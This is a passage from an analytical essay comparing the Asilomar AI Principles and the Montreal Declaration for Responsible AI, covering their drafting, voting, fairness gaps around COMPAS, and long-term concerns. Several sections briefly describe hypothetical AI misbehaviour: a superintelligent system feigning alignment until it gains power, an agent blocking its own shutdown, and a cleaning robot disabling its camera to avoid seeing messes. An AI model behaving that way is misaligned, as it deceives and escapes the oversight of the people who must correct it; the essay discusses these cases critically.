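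Asilomar is best known for a 1975 meeting where about 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, agreed on safety conditions for genetic engineering. Scientists still cite the meeting as a model of responsible self-regulation. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that it is a bad model and that the institute copied its faults.

### Who attended

The institute chose the guests. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists them and the programme, which had five three-hour main sessions. Friday began with a general opening in the morning, followed by an afternoon session on jobs and the economy. Saturday's sessions covered human-level AI and superintelligence. The last session, on Sunday morning, covered law, policy and ethics.

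Anthony Romero, the executive director of the ACLU, spoke on Sunday, as did Kate Crawford, Ryan Calo and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. Meredith Whittaker also attended. The people concerned with advanced AI included Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei, and many of them had just spent two days at a workshop for researchers funded by the institute. Some sceptics also came, including Andrew Ng, who had compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He sat on an economics panel.

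Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) is a participant's account. The blogger suggested, half joking, that the organisers had put an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle of several days on subjects such as weapons and biased algorithms so that researchers could attend without embarrassment. AI safety had been close to taboo, and one speaker described a postdoc who hid his interest in it from his professor, who was secretly studying it too.

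If the blogger was right, the present-day topics made the long-term ones more respectable. That would be a reason to put both on one programme without connecting them. But this is one person's impression, and economics and law had as much time as human-level AI and superintelligence. Cade Metz of *WIRED* also reported that the researchers at Asilomar were concerned with more immediate matters.

### Drafting by survey and vote

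The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers produced the list:

1. They read existing reports on AI and compiled a long list of opinions about how society should manage it.
2. They looked for overlaps and reduced the opinions to a set of principles.
3. They surveyed the guests before the conference and revised the list significantly.
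4. Small groups discussed the revised list at the conference. They proposed new principles, improved others and sometimes wrote several competing versions of the same one.
5. The organisers surveyed everyone on each version and kept only principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported.

Some of the sources are easy to recognise. Principle 14 is nearly the same as the Partnership on AI's first tenet, and principle 4 closely follows its eighth. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), Lin, a philosopher who attended, said he signed because he regarded the list as a "meta-analysis" of proposals from groups such as IEEE and the White House, which he thought was more useful than another new set.

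The 90 percent threshold gave a small minority a veto. If 160 people voted, 17 could block any wording, even for different reasons. If someone had proposed "Developers must test AI systems for racial bias before selling them," a few people might have objected to the cost, a few to the word "must" and a few to singling out race, and together they could have defeated it. None of those objections applies to "AI should benefit as many people as possible."

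Fairness researchers and civil-liberties groups probably had too few people at Asilomar to block a principle on their own, while MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the other long-term institutes together had enough. Perhaps nobody proposed a principle on bias, so this doesn't mean that anyone voted one down.

The threshold also measured only whether people agreed with a principle's wording, whatever their reasons. A survey would count Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, as a supporter of principle 19, which warns against assuming limits to what AI can do. He told the Future of Life Institute that he agreed with it because scientists should avoid unjustified assumptions, but that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists.

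The 90 percent threshold applied to each principle separately, so agreement on the whole list could also have been much lower. If a different tenth of the participants had rejected each principle, everyone could have rejected at least two of the 23. The full list would have had the support of nine-tenths of the participants if the same tenth had rejected every principle.

The institute's account does not name any principle that failed or give the competing versions. Some of the final wording looks like compromise. Principle 6 requires AI systems to be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetimes, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". A month earlier, *Ethically Aligned Design* had asked for verifiable safety without that qualification. Principle 13 prohibits only "unreasonable" limits on liberty. The small groups may have added these qualifications, or the organisers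 may have written them from the start.

Slate Star Codex called most of the principles "generic platitudes", but people at some tables reportedly almost came to blows while discussing them. At the blogger's table, a Harvard professor calmly explained the moral idea behind each proposal.

### The 23 principles

The table paraphrases the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

| Heading | Principle | What it asks for |
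|---|---|---|
| Research issues | 1. Research goal | Create beneficial intelligence, not undirected intelligence |
| | 2. Research funding | Fund research on the beneficial use of AI alongside AI itself |
| | 3. Science-policy link | Healthy exchange between researchers and policymakers |
| | 4. Research culture | Cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers and developers |
| | 5. Race avoidance | Cooperation between teams so that nobody cuts corners on safety |
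| Ethics and values | 6. Safety | Systems that are safe and secure throughout their lives |
| | 7. Failure transparency | A way to find out why an AI system caused harm |
| | 8. Judicial transparency | An explanation, which a competent human authority can audit, from any autonomous system involved in a judicial decision |
| | 9. Responsibility | Designers and builders of advanced AI who accept a share of moral responsibility for its effects |
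| | 10. Value alignment | Assurance that highly autonomous systems will act in line with human values |
| | 11. Human values | Compatibility with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity |
| | 12. Personal privacy | People's control over the data they generate |
| | 13. Liberty and privacy | No unreasonable loss of liberty when people apply AI to personal data |
| | 14. Shared benefit | Benefits for as many people as possible |
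| | 15. Shared prosperity | Broad sharing of the wealth AI creates |
| | 16. Human control | Human choice about whether and how to delegate decisions to AI |
| | 17. Non-subversion | Respect for civic processes from those who control highly advanced AI |
| | 18. AI arms race | No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
| Longer-term issues | 19. Capability caution | No strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI |
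| | 20. Importance | Care and resources that match the change advanced AI could bring |
| | 21. Risks | Planning and mitigation in proportion to expected impact |
| | 22. Recursive self-improvement | Strict controls on systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly |
| | 23. Common good | Superintelligence only for all humanity and in line with widely shared ideals |

The headings do not separate deployed algorithms from future agents. Value alignment and non-subversion concern very advanced systems but appear under ethics and values, next to privacy. The strongest wording, "must", appears only in principles 13, 21 and 22, and the last two are in the longer-term group. All the others use "should", except principle 9, which describes designers and builders as having a responsibility.

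### The principles nearest to fairness

None of the principles mentions bias or discrimination. The word "fair" appears once, in a research question under principle 2 about how to make legal systems "more fair and efficient". A very similar question for the Sunday session was how to make legal systems, treaties and algorithms fairer. Principle 2 does not mention fairer algorithms. Someone may have removed algorithms from the list, or the organisers may have written the two questions separately.

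Principle 8, on judicial transparency, is the most relevant to the dispute over COMPAS. It covers "any involvement" in judicial decisions, so a company could not avoid it by pointing out that a judge has the final say. The company could, however, argue that COMPAS is not an "autonomous system" because it just adds up weighted answers.

Even if the principle applies, the explanation only has to satisfy a "competent human authority". Northpointe could show its weights to a state auditor in private and never explain a score to the defendant. The principle doesn't require the score to be accurate or its error rates to be equal across groups, so an auditor could understand the whole calculation and still not know whether to side with ProPublica or Northpointe.

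Principle 13 would give a defendant a better argument, although it was probably written with surveillance in mind. Courts apply COMPAS to personal data, and a high score can keep someone in jail, which is a clear loss of liberty. A defendant could argue that detention is unreasonable if the score wrongly flags people like them much more often than others. But the principle gives no standard for what is reasonable, so a court could reject the argument.

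The privacy right in principle 12 is narrower. It covers data that people generate, and Blue and Hogan object that it leaves out data that others collect about people. For COMPAS, the right might cover a defendant's own answers but not the criminal record that supplies the rest of the data. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Guruduth Banavar of IBM went further and wanted people to control the "persona" that AI creates from their data. A risk score is such a persona, so his version would also cover the score.

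A developer could even use principle 14 to defend a program that harms a minority. In the example based on Moritz Hardt's filter for false names, the program wrongly flags half of the minority but works for 98 percent of people with real names, so the developer could say it benefits as many people as possible. In his interview with Conn, Lin objected to this way of thinking because it can permit severe harm to a small group if everyone else gains enough. He thought the principle needed rights alongside it. Principle 11 mentions rights, but nothing in the list gives it priority over principle 14.

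Principle 15, "Shared Prosperity", is about sharing the wealth AI creates. Yoshua Bengio, who led a machine-learning institute in Montreal, supported it on safety grounds. He told the Future of Life Institute that people in violent or unequal societies are more likely to misuse AI or handle it irresponsibly, so sharing its benefits makes everyone safer. This is a real causal link between justice and safety, but it applies more to economic inequality than to biased software, and it is not in the text of the principle.

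### Three principles tested on a bail score and a capable agent

The principles of failure transparency, value alignment and human control seem general enough to apply to any AI system, but each gives quite different results when applied to a bail score and to a highly capable agent.

**Failure transparency.** Investigators can find out exactly how much each answer added to a bail score, but it is harder to tell whether the score did any harm. If a court detains someone who scored 8, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Investigators therefore need statistics about groups of people as well as an explanation of the individual score.

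When a capable agent causes harm, people may see the harm clearly but not the reason for it. Slate Star Codex reports that the opacity of machine learning came up repeatedly at the conference, and uses it to connect concerns about deployed algorithms with concerns about future intelligent agents. A prisoner might ask why he was denied parole and learn that nobody can find out. A superintelligent system with equally obscure reasoning might appear to follow human values until it had enough power to stop following them. In both cases, good average performance does not explain why the system acts as it does.

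This is one of the best links anyone drew at Asilomar, but it fits a parole system that uses a complicated neural network better than it fits COMPAS, whose fixed weights people could read if Northpointe published them. The principle also applies only after a system has caused harm, whereas people would need to detect a deceptive agent's intentions before it causes harm.

Principle 10, on value alignment, covers only "highly autonomous" systems, which excludes COMPAS. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who helped organise the conference and co-chaired IEEE's committee on embedding values, wanted it to also cover systems where a person makes the final decision, which would include a bail score. But she told the Future of Life Institute that the system's values should align with those of the person working with it. In a courtroom that person is the judge, so the defendant's interests could still go unrepresented.

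For capable agents, researchers at the conference discussed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches what people do and infers what they value. Another proposal was to make an agent uncertain about its goals, so that it treats rewards as clues to what people want. According to Slate Star Codex, such an agent might accept being turned off because the person turning it off could know better.

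A small example shows why. Suppose a robot thinks an action has a 70 percent chance of helping people, worth 10 points, and a 30 percent chance of hurting them, worth minus 10. If it acts without asking, it expects 7 − 3 = 4 points. If it lets a well-informed person stop it whenever the action would hurt people, it expects 7 points. If the person makes the wrong choice in a fraction *e* of cases, the robot's expected score from deferring is

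$$0.7 \times 10(1-e) - 0.3 \times 10e = 7 - 10e$$

Deferring is still better than acting alone as long as the person is wrong less than 30 percent of the time. A robot certain that its action was good would have no reason to ask. The technical attendees thought the idea was feasible but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning from scratch.

Fairness also matters for these methods. If a system learned its values by observing judges who had treated Black defendants more harshly, it might treat that harshness as a human value. Researchers would have to decide which human behaviour was worth copying, just as the designer of a hiring filter has to decide which past decisions to train it on. Principle 10 refers only to "human values", and principle 2 lists the choice of values as an open research question.

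COMPAS easily satisfies principle 16 (Human Control). Officials in Broward County and Wisconsin chose to use the score and what to use it for, and a human judge threw out Paul Zilly's plea deal. The problem was how people used their control, and the principle gives defendants no say in those choices. The principle matters much more for a capable agent, because people might not be able to control it. An agent that prevented people from switching it off would clearly violate the principle.

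Lin didn't think people needed control over every decision. He gave the example of a car that swerves into someone. When a human driver does this by reflex, it is an accident, but when software does it, it may look premeditated because someone programmed or trained the software in advance. How much control people need depends on the decision, and the principle does not distinguish between kinds of decisions.

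### The longer-term principles

Principle 19 warns against assuming that AI capabilities have a low ceiling. This is compatible with the White House's claim that general AI was decades away, which concerned timing rather than limits. Under the principle, people may still assume that AI will become extremely capable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, recommended doing so, as cryptographers assume the worst about attackers. He thought people would still be in good shape if the assumption proved wrong, but this ignores the cost of preparing, which worried Weld.

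Principle 20 concerns the profound change that "advanced AI" could bring. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who represented IEEE on a conference panel, told the Future of Life Institute that AI would change society profoundly before it was advanced, so people had to plan for current systems too. She and Rossi both signed the principles, but each wanted a principle written for future systems to cover those already in use, and the published wording did not go that far.

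Principle 21 comes closest to a rule for setting priorities. It requires that efforts to reduce a risk be proportionate to its "expected impact", which people normally calculate by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. Lin warned that this calculation could fail for very large harms, giving the example of a catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001 percent. If it killed all 7.5 billion people then alive, the expected loss would be 75 lives. Including a trillion future people who would never be born raises the expected loss to about 10,000.

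COMPAS wrongly labelled 1,154 people in ProPublica's Broward data as higher risk. Whether a distant catastrophe deserves more attention than such errors depends on how many future people one counts and how one weighs a death against an unjustified detention. The principle doesn't specify either, although its phrase "especially catastrophic or existential risks" suggests giving the catastrophe priority.

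Principle 22 concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would improve its own design, become better at designing AI as a result, and repeat the process. The principle requires strict safety and control measures for systems designed to do this, but does not describe the measures. They could mean the verifiable safety in principle 6 and the human choice about delegation in principle 16, though the text does not connect the three principles.

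Principle 23 descends from the common good principle in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom wrote that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The Asilomar version puts the ideals first and adds "rather than one state or organization", which makes the prohibition explicit. A company that built superintelligence mainly for its shareholders would violate the principle, as would a government that built it for military dominance.

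Bostrom also suggested that a company could act on the principle by promising in advance to share with everyone any profits above some enormous amount, such as a trillion dollars a year. The Asilomar list has no such mechanism. Lin thought that principle 23 might be the most ambitious of all and that agreeing on a common set of values would be hard.

Principle 23, the last, draws most on the earlier ones. Its phrase "benefit of all humanity" extends shared prosperity to superintelligence, and the dignity, rights and freedoms in principle 11 could supply some of its widely shared ideals. These links are only thematic, and readers have to infer them because principle 23 does not refer to either earlier principle.

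### Who signed and who objected

More than 1,500 people had signed by the end of January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). The total later reached 5,720, including 1,797 AI and robotics researchers, according to the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). Signatories included Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Romero of the ACLU, according to the Future of Life Institute's announcement of California's support. Romero's signature shows that the head of a major civil-liberties group found the list acceptable, but not that he thought it dealt adequately with discrimination.

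Blue and Hogan criticise the process more than the wording. They argue that the institute used the conference to promote longtermism, a view that gives great moral weight to protecting people in the far future. They also argue that the process left the public out and served technology companies, and that experts who stood to profit from AI presented themselves as the right people to decide how society should govern it.

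Part of this criticism is based on mistakes. Blue and Hogan write that more than 1,000 people attended, about six times the number on the institute's lists, and that Whittaker was absent, although the institute names her in the group photograph. They describe the conference as being about existential risk and "doomsday speculations", but it also had sessions on jobs and law. Their main objection still holds. Attendance was by invitation, company leaders took part in the vote, and people who had been scored by systems such as COMPAS had no organised voice of their own, although the ACLU could speak for some of them.

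The comparison with the 1975 meeting also supports their case. Paul Berg, who organised that meeting, believed it had succeeded because scientists discussed plausible risks that they knew how to handle. He later warned that this kind of self-governance would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. People from Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Apple attended the 2017 Asilomar meeting.

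In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited two critics onto its podcast: Andrew Maynard, who had attended the conference, and Jack Stilgoe of University College London. In *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), Maynard said that spending millions on a hypothetical superintelligence at the expense of work on algorithmic bias made no sense as a balance of risks. Stilgoe agreed and added that when scientists meet to assess a risk, they tend to frame it so that the solution is technical. For superintelligence, he said, that usually meant more AI, built by engineers, instead of decisions by politicians.

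Conn, who hosted the episode, did not defend the conference's guest list. The institute also responded by opening the principles to public comment online, after the vote had fixed the text. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists articles on subjects including superintelligence, income inequality, privacy and the arms race. None of the titles mentions courts, bias or discrimination.

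### California's resolutions

In 2018 California's legislature adopted a resolution, ACR 215, supporting the principles as guiding values for AI development and public policy. Assemblyman Kevin Kiley led the effort, and nobody in either house voted against it. In 2023 Assemblymember Josh Hoover introduced an almost identical resolution, ACR 96. It is unclear whether both houses adopted it.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) shows how easily people could misread the list. Hoover wrote that the resolution included ethical principles such as fairness, but none of the 23 principles mentions fairness. The committee's analyst wrote that the resolution did not specifically address the existential threat in a recent statement by AI leaders, although the resolution reproduces in full principle 21, which mentions "existential risks".

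The same analysis lists bills that would have imposed duties. Two had stalled in appropriations committees: one to regulate automated decision tools, and one to create a state office with powers to minimise bias in the government's automated systems. A third, for an inventory of the state's high-risk decision systems, was awaiting a hearing. Supporting the Asilomar principles cost the state nothing and required nothing of any company, which helps to explain the unanimous votes.

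### Later judgements by the organisers

In March 2023 the institute quoted principle 20 in an open letter, said that developers were not doing the planning and management the principle required, and asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

In 2025 it went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that development could be done safely and controllably, and with strong public support. More than 106,000 people have signed the statement. Principle 23 had allowed anyone to pursue superintelligence for the right purpose, whether or not the public supported it. The 2025 statement requires that support, which partly answers the complaint that experts had decided for everyone else.

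The institute has also changed whom it invites. The Verge reported in 2026 that the institute had invited nobody from the AI industry to help with its new declaration on AI, and described the Asilomar list as more optimistic. Emilia Javorsky, a director at the institute, called the exclusion "a very deliberate design choice". In February 2026 Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote that safety and basic rights should not depend on a company's internal policy, and asked lawmakers to put the most popular limits into law.

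These decisions imply a fairly harsh judgment of voluntary principles agreed with company leaders, though the institute still describes the Asilomar list as one of the earliest and most influential of its kind. Both assessments could be true, because other groups may have copied the principles while laboratories ignored them.

### The four questions applied to the Asilomar principles

The Asilomar AI Principles do not identify a common cause of unfair algorithms and unsafe agents. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, came close to identifying one when she told the Future of Life Institute that robots would "try to optimize whatever we tell them to do" rather than revolt. The same tendency would also explain a hiring filter that copies a company's past prejudices. Dragan offered it as a reason for value alignment, which the principles limit to highly autonomous systems.

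Failure transparency is the best requirement that covers both deployed algorithms and future agents, because investigators could do substantive work on harm caused by either a bail score or an agent. It is still weaker than IEEE's proposal to register each system's intended use and reward function, which investigators could examine before any harm occurred.

Principle 21 gives a rule for conflicts over money and attention, but people can get opposite answers from it depending on whose lives they count. The Asilomar principles include no rule for conflicts between openness and caution. Principle 4 favours transparency among researchers, while principle 22 requires strict control of self-improving systems. A laboratory that discovered how to build such a system could cite principle 4 to justify publishing the method or principle 22 to justify withholding it.

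An editor could delete principles 19 to 23 without changing a word of the first 18, or delete judicial transparency and both privacy principles without affecting the principle on superintelligence. The voting procedure made this independence likely because each principle needed 90 percent support separately. Making one principle depend on another, or ranking the two, would have risked losing the votes of everyone who disliked either.

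## The Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI (2017–2018)

The Université de Montréal presented the first draft of the Montreal Declaration on 3 November 2017, at the end of a two-day forum on AI and society. The organisers then took the draft to public libraries and other venues, and more than 500 people discussed it in about 15 workshops, whereas the Asilomar principles had come from a vote among invited guests. The finished declaration appeared on 4 December 2018, with ten principles instead of the draft's seven.

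Experts wrote both versions of the declaration. Nine people wrote the draft, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had attended Asilomar, and Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the project. The draft gave each of its seven values a single sentence. In an interim report in June 2018, the team explained that it had deliberately kept the draft simple and uncontroversial so that the public could interpret and complete it (Déclaration de Montréal, 2018).

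According to openparliament.ca, Dilhac later gave a Canadian parliamentary committee three reasons for consulting citizens: AI affects everyone, experts alone cannot settle moral dilemmas for a diverse society, and people will not trust AI if they have had no say in it. He added that companies must stop wanting to write the ethical principles themselves. Companies had written the Partnership on AI's tenets, and their leaders had voted on the Asilomar principles.

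### How a workshop ran

The library sessions lasted three hours, and larger sessions in Montreal and Quebec City took a whole day. After an introduction to AI and its ethics, groups of six to ten people, each with a facilitator, read a short story set in Quebec in 2025. Each person used sticky notes to list the problems they saw in the story. The group discussed the notes and chose two or three problems to deal with first, usually by voting with coloured stickers. The participants then proposed measures for 2018 to 2020 and wrote the front page of an imaginary 2020 newspaper announcing one of them.

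The team used 18 scenarios about health, education, work, cities, and the courts and police. In one, an algorithm predicts that a defendant will probably reoffend, but the judge puts her on probation. The prediction doesn't account for a new rehabilitation programme because the algorithm has no data on it. The scenario resembles the COMPAS dispute, but it also involves what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls distributional shift, because the new programme makes past cases a poor guide. The team did not use that term, but the scenario is relevant to both fairness and safety research.

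At one library, eight people discussed a scenario in which self-driving cars travel in fast lanes behind barriers while cyclists and pedestrians protest. They worried that hackers could attack the whole system, that rich districts would get better settings than poor ones, and that people would lose the freedom to change their route. On their front page, they announced courses in public libraries on how to live with the cars, adjust their algorithms and join the city committee in charge of them. The discussion had moved far from the usual question of whom a car should hit in an accident.

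The team defended its use of many small tables with an argument from the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician. Suppose that *n* people, an odd number, each answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a probability *p* of being right. The majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If *p* is 0.6, a majority of three people is right about 65 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven about 75 percent. If *p* is 0.4, those figures fall to 35 and 25 percent, so adding badly informed people makes the result worse. The team therefore gave participants information and let them deliberate to try to raise *p*, and repeated the exercise with new groups. The team admitted that deliberation breaks the condition of independence. The tables were not fully independent of each other either, since the team had prepared the scenarios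 for all of them. Condorcet's argument also applies only to questions with a right answer, and there may not be one when people decide whether privacy matters more than health.

Nearly equal numbers of men and women took part, but most participants had studied beyond secondary school and many were under 35. The workshops were far more open than the Asilomar conference, though their participants were not representative of Quebec's population.

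### From seven values to ten principles

Participants in the first round of workshops sat at 45 tables. The table below shows how often they prioritized a problem related to each of the draft's values, and what became of each value in the final Declaration.

| Value in the draft | Tables that gave it priority (of 45) | Place in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 29 | Principle 9, responsibility |
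| Autonomy | 26 | Principle 2, respect for autonomy |
| Privacy | 25 | Principle 3, protection of privacy and intimacy |
| Well-being | 23 | Principle 1, well-being |
| Knowledge | 21 | No principle of its own; parts of it are in principles 2 and 5 |
| Justice | 21 | Principle 6, equity, and principle 7, diversity inclusion |
| Democracy | 16 | Principle 5, democratic participation |
| Not in the draft | – | Principle 4, solidarity; principle 8, prudence; principle 10, sustainable development |

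Some changes match what participants said quite closely. The draft's sentence on responsibility stated only that people who develop AI should work against its risks. At a session on 13 March 2018, participants at a table discussing a preventive arrest wrote that a final decision must always involve a human, and most participants in the other sectors agreed. The final text contains such a rule for decisions that affect someone's life, quality of life or reputation, but it applies only "where time and circumstance permit".

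Participants also wanted to know which criteria an algorithm had used, but twice someone warned that transparency could help hackers. The draft did not address this conflict. The final text gives the public access to the code that public authorities use to make decisions, except where misuse of an algorithm would carry a high risk of serious danger.

The environmental principle has a similar history. One participant complained that people forgot the energy and space needed to store so much data, and in June the team listed the environment as a possible new principle. The team also proposed splitting justice into diversity, covering discrimination, and equity, covering access to the benefits of AI. The drafters split it but put the ban on discrimination under equity.

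This doesn't prove that the workshops caused the changes, because experts analysed the results and wrote the final text, and they could have found the same ideas elsewhere. But the team had recorded these points six months before the declaration was finished, which is stronger evidence of influence than anyone has for the surveys at Asilomar.

### What the ten principles require

The Montréal Declaration (2018) has about 60 sub-principles, and many of them are much more specific than anything in the Asilomar list. Five of the ten principles matter less for this comparison:

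- **Well-being** covers all sentient beings, and requires AI to help improve people's health, living conditions and working conditions.
- **Privacy and intimacy** gives people extensive control over their data and a right to disconnect.
- **Solidarity** opposes replacing people in work that depends on good human relationships, such as care.
- **Diversity inclusion** opposes confining people to a profile built from their past data.
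- **Sustainable development** requires efficient hardware, less waste and less damage to ecosystems.

**Equity** contains the declaration's main rule on bias. Developers must design and train AI so that it does not "create, reinforce, or reproduce discrimination", including discrimination based on social, sexual, ethnic, cultural or religious differences. The word "reproduce" matters for COMPAS because a score that predicts arrests accurately would still reproduce any racial bias in policing. However, the declaration does not specify a measure of fairness, so ProPublica and Northpointe could each claim that the clause supports their position.

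The other equity clauses require AI to help end domination based on differences of power, wealth or knowledge, and to reduce social inequality. They also require acceptable working conditions at every stage, from mining raw materials to processing data. The Montreal Declaration also calls on society to recognise people's online activity as labour, because it helps algorithms to function and creates value.

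The democratic participation principle would have helped Paul Zilly more than any other. It entitles people to a justification, in language they understand, for decisions that affect their life or reputation. The justification must name the most important factors and take the form people would expect from a human decision-maker. The Asilomar principles required only an explanation that satisfied a "competent human authority". The Montreal Declaration's rule on public code would also have made the COMPAS weights available to everyone in Wisconsin and Broward County, unless an official could show that publishing them was dangerous.

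Other clauses under this principle require developers to understand how their systems work when those systems make important decisions, and require people to report errors and security breaches to the authorities and anyone affected. Citizens should be able to debate the aims and limits of public systems. People should also be able to tell whether AI made a decision about them and whether they are talking to a chatbot.

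**Respect for autonomy** protects people's freedom to follow their own idea of a good life. It rules out using surveillance, scoring or incentives to press a particular lifestyle on people, and it bars public institutions from using AI to promote one. This would restrict the smart refrigerator in a workshop scenario, which steers a family towards healthier food while the insurer may share the savings. The principle also requires education in digital skills, opposes the use of AI to spread lies, and warns against systems that create dependence by capturing attention or imitating people.

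Under the **Prudence** principle, developers should anticipate harmful consequences as far as possible. They must protect users' data, consider how others could misuse their research, and test products for reliability and security before release. In sectors where failures are especially dangerous, companies and public institutions should tell others worldwide about the flaws they discover. Testing before release suits a hiring filter, but a very capable agent could do damage during development, which is why IEEE's general-AI committee had asked for secure test environments.

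The **Responsibility** principle includes the rule about human decisions and a stricter rule that humans must always make the decision to kill, with no exception for time or circumstances. Under this principle, only people can be responsible for decisions based on an AI recommendation. People who authorise AI to commit a crime, or negligently allow it to, are responsible for the crime.

The last clause under responsibility is harder to defend. Under this clause, it is "not reasonable" to blame an AI's developers or users for harm it causes if it is reliable and was used as intended. The glossary sets the minimum for reliability at a 51 percent chance of success. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS was right about roughly 65 percent of both Black and white defendants, so Northpointe could call it reliable and deny blame for mistakes in bail decisions. The cleaning robot raises the same problem, because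 it could deliver its box 99 times out of 100, and so be very reliable at its task, while breaking a vase on every trip.

### No ranking, but some limits

The declaration opens with a reading guide, which states that the principles have no hierarchy, though circumstances can give one more weight than another. "As a general rule", where one principle applies limits where another does. The preamble adds only that readers should interpret the principles coherently and consider the local context.

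This could easily be an excuse for avoiding hard choices, but Dilhac gave the parliamentary committee an example of how it might work. Privacy may count for less in medicine if using the data improves patients' health and each patient consents. The first condition comes from the principle of well-being and the second from autonomy. A hospital could apply this test. A case the team had raised in June would fail it, because the medical application in that case cures serious diseases with data that people never agreed to share.

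The test works because refusing consent acts as a veto. The declaration provides no similar veto in the conflict over COMPAS, where both sides appeal to equity. Interpreting the principles together therefore does not help a court decide which errors to accept.

### What the declaration contains about future AI

The declaration does not mention general AI, superintelligence or people losing control of AI, though the team knew of these subjects. The June report described machines that plot to get rid of humanity as a popular image that distracts from the ordinary algorithms people use every day. It also said that AI able to choose society's moral aims would create a far more serious problem for humanity than any current one. The team set this problem aside because it expected only human intelligence to choose such aims in the short and medium term.

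The draft came slightly closer to the subject than the final version. Its preamble described "ethical machines" that could, in the long term, make decisions according to moral principles, and raised the question of whether building them would be responsible. Its sentence on autonomy called for people to control the autonomy of computer systems responsibly. The final preamble and autonomy principle contain neither passage. Workshop participants had mostly discussed autonomy as their own freedom to refuse a recommendation or live without a device, and the final principle concerns that freedom.

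The declaration does include several other concerns about where AI might lead:

| Concern | Requirement | Difference from the long-term concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous decisions | A person makes the final decision on serious matters if time permits | Assumes that the system will accept being overruled |
| Lethal force | A person always makes the decision to kill | Concerns who gives the order, not whether a machine would obey it |
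| Machines presented as persons | Users can recognise a chatbot, and AI does not create dependence by imitating people | Protects users from confusion, not operators from an agent that deceives them |
| Misuse | Developers limit harmful uses and restrict dangerous algorithms | The harmful intentions belong to people |
| Environmental cost | Hardware uses less energy and produces less waste | May last for generations, but does not depend on how capable AI becomes |

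These concerns are serious, and some may affect people for a very long time, but they differ from the long-term concerns of the White House report, *Ethically Aligned Design* and the Asilomar principles, which involved systems that might pursue the wrong goal and resist correction. The closest Montreal clause requires people to be able to verify at all times that AI is doing what they programmed it for and what they use it for. Checking this would reveal the problem with a cleaning robot that switched off its camera to avoid seeing a mess, but might not with one that broke a vase while cleaning, because that robot would still be doing its job.

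The Montreal Declaration's narrower scope has clear advantages. Its wording did not have to suit both a county court and a laboratory building superintelligence, so it could include rules about public code and personal justifications. Its clauses also refer to each other's subjects more than the Asilomar principles do. But the declaration is coherent largely because it leaves out concerns about future intelligent agents, so it does not connect them with concerns about deployed algorithms.

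Leaving out advanced AI was also riskier than it looked in 2018. In the June report, the team wrote that intelligent machines were still tools for well-defined tasks, and that people could usually recognise a chatbot within minutes. By 2025, the year in which the scenarios take place, people were using a single chatbot to write software, discuss their health and draft legal letters. The clauses on chatbots still apply to it, but the team had not asked participants to imagine such a general system.

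### Yoshua Bengio's change of view

Bengio's own priorities in 2018 were similar to the declaration's. In *The Montréal Declaration*, an article published that December, Bengio (2018) wrote that autonomous weapons had worried him from the start, followed by job losses. He also described how biased data can get worse over time. If police send more officers to a district that software has marked as risky, the officers report more crimes there, and the new reports make the district look even riskier. He wanted governments to force companies to use methods that reduce discrimination. The article contains nothing about people losing control of AI.

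His public position changed in 2023. That March he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. In July he told a US Senate committee that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. He has since warned repeatedly that people could lose control of such systems. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI designed to explain and predict without pursuing its own goals.

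By his own account, Bengio's estimate of when general AI would arrive changed a great deal. That probably helps to explain why he helped write a declaration that does not mention superintelligence, even though he had heard the arguments about it at Asilomar. The White House had also assumed that general AI was far away when it gave long-term concerns little weight. The other authors may have had different reasons, and they may not share Bengio's later view.

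### Criticism and later use

Raso (2024), who teaches law at McGill University in Montreal, argues in *Responsible AI* that the consultation was opaque. Raso could not find out who took part, what they discussed or how far they could dissent. The June report provides some of this information, naming the participants who agreed to be named and following two discussion tables from their first notes to their newspaper front pages.

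Some participants wanted a moratorium on AI or wanted the state to nationalise it, and others objected that writing ethical principles for AI amounted to endorsing it. The final Declaration prohibits particular uses, such as oppressive surveillance, but does not call for a moratorium or nationalisation. The team overstated how much participants agreed. It wrote that every table supported new legal rules, training and independent bodies to oversee AI, but by its own counts, 34 of the 45 tables proposed legal rules, 29 proposed training and 26 proposed oversight bodies.

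Raso also objects that the team had no experts from race studies, disability studies or other fields with a long record of criticising technology. The credits include professors of design, public health and library science, so the team was broader than the computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers Raso describes. But race and disability appear in none of their titles, and people from those fields might have insisted on discussing specific systems that had already harmed someone.

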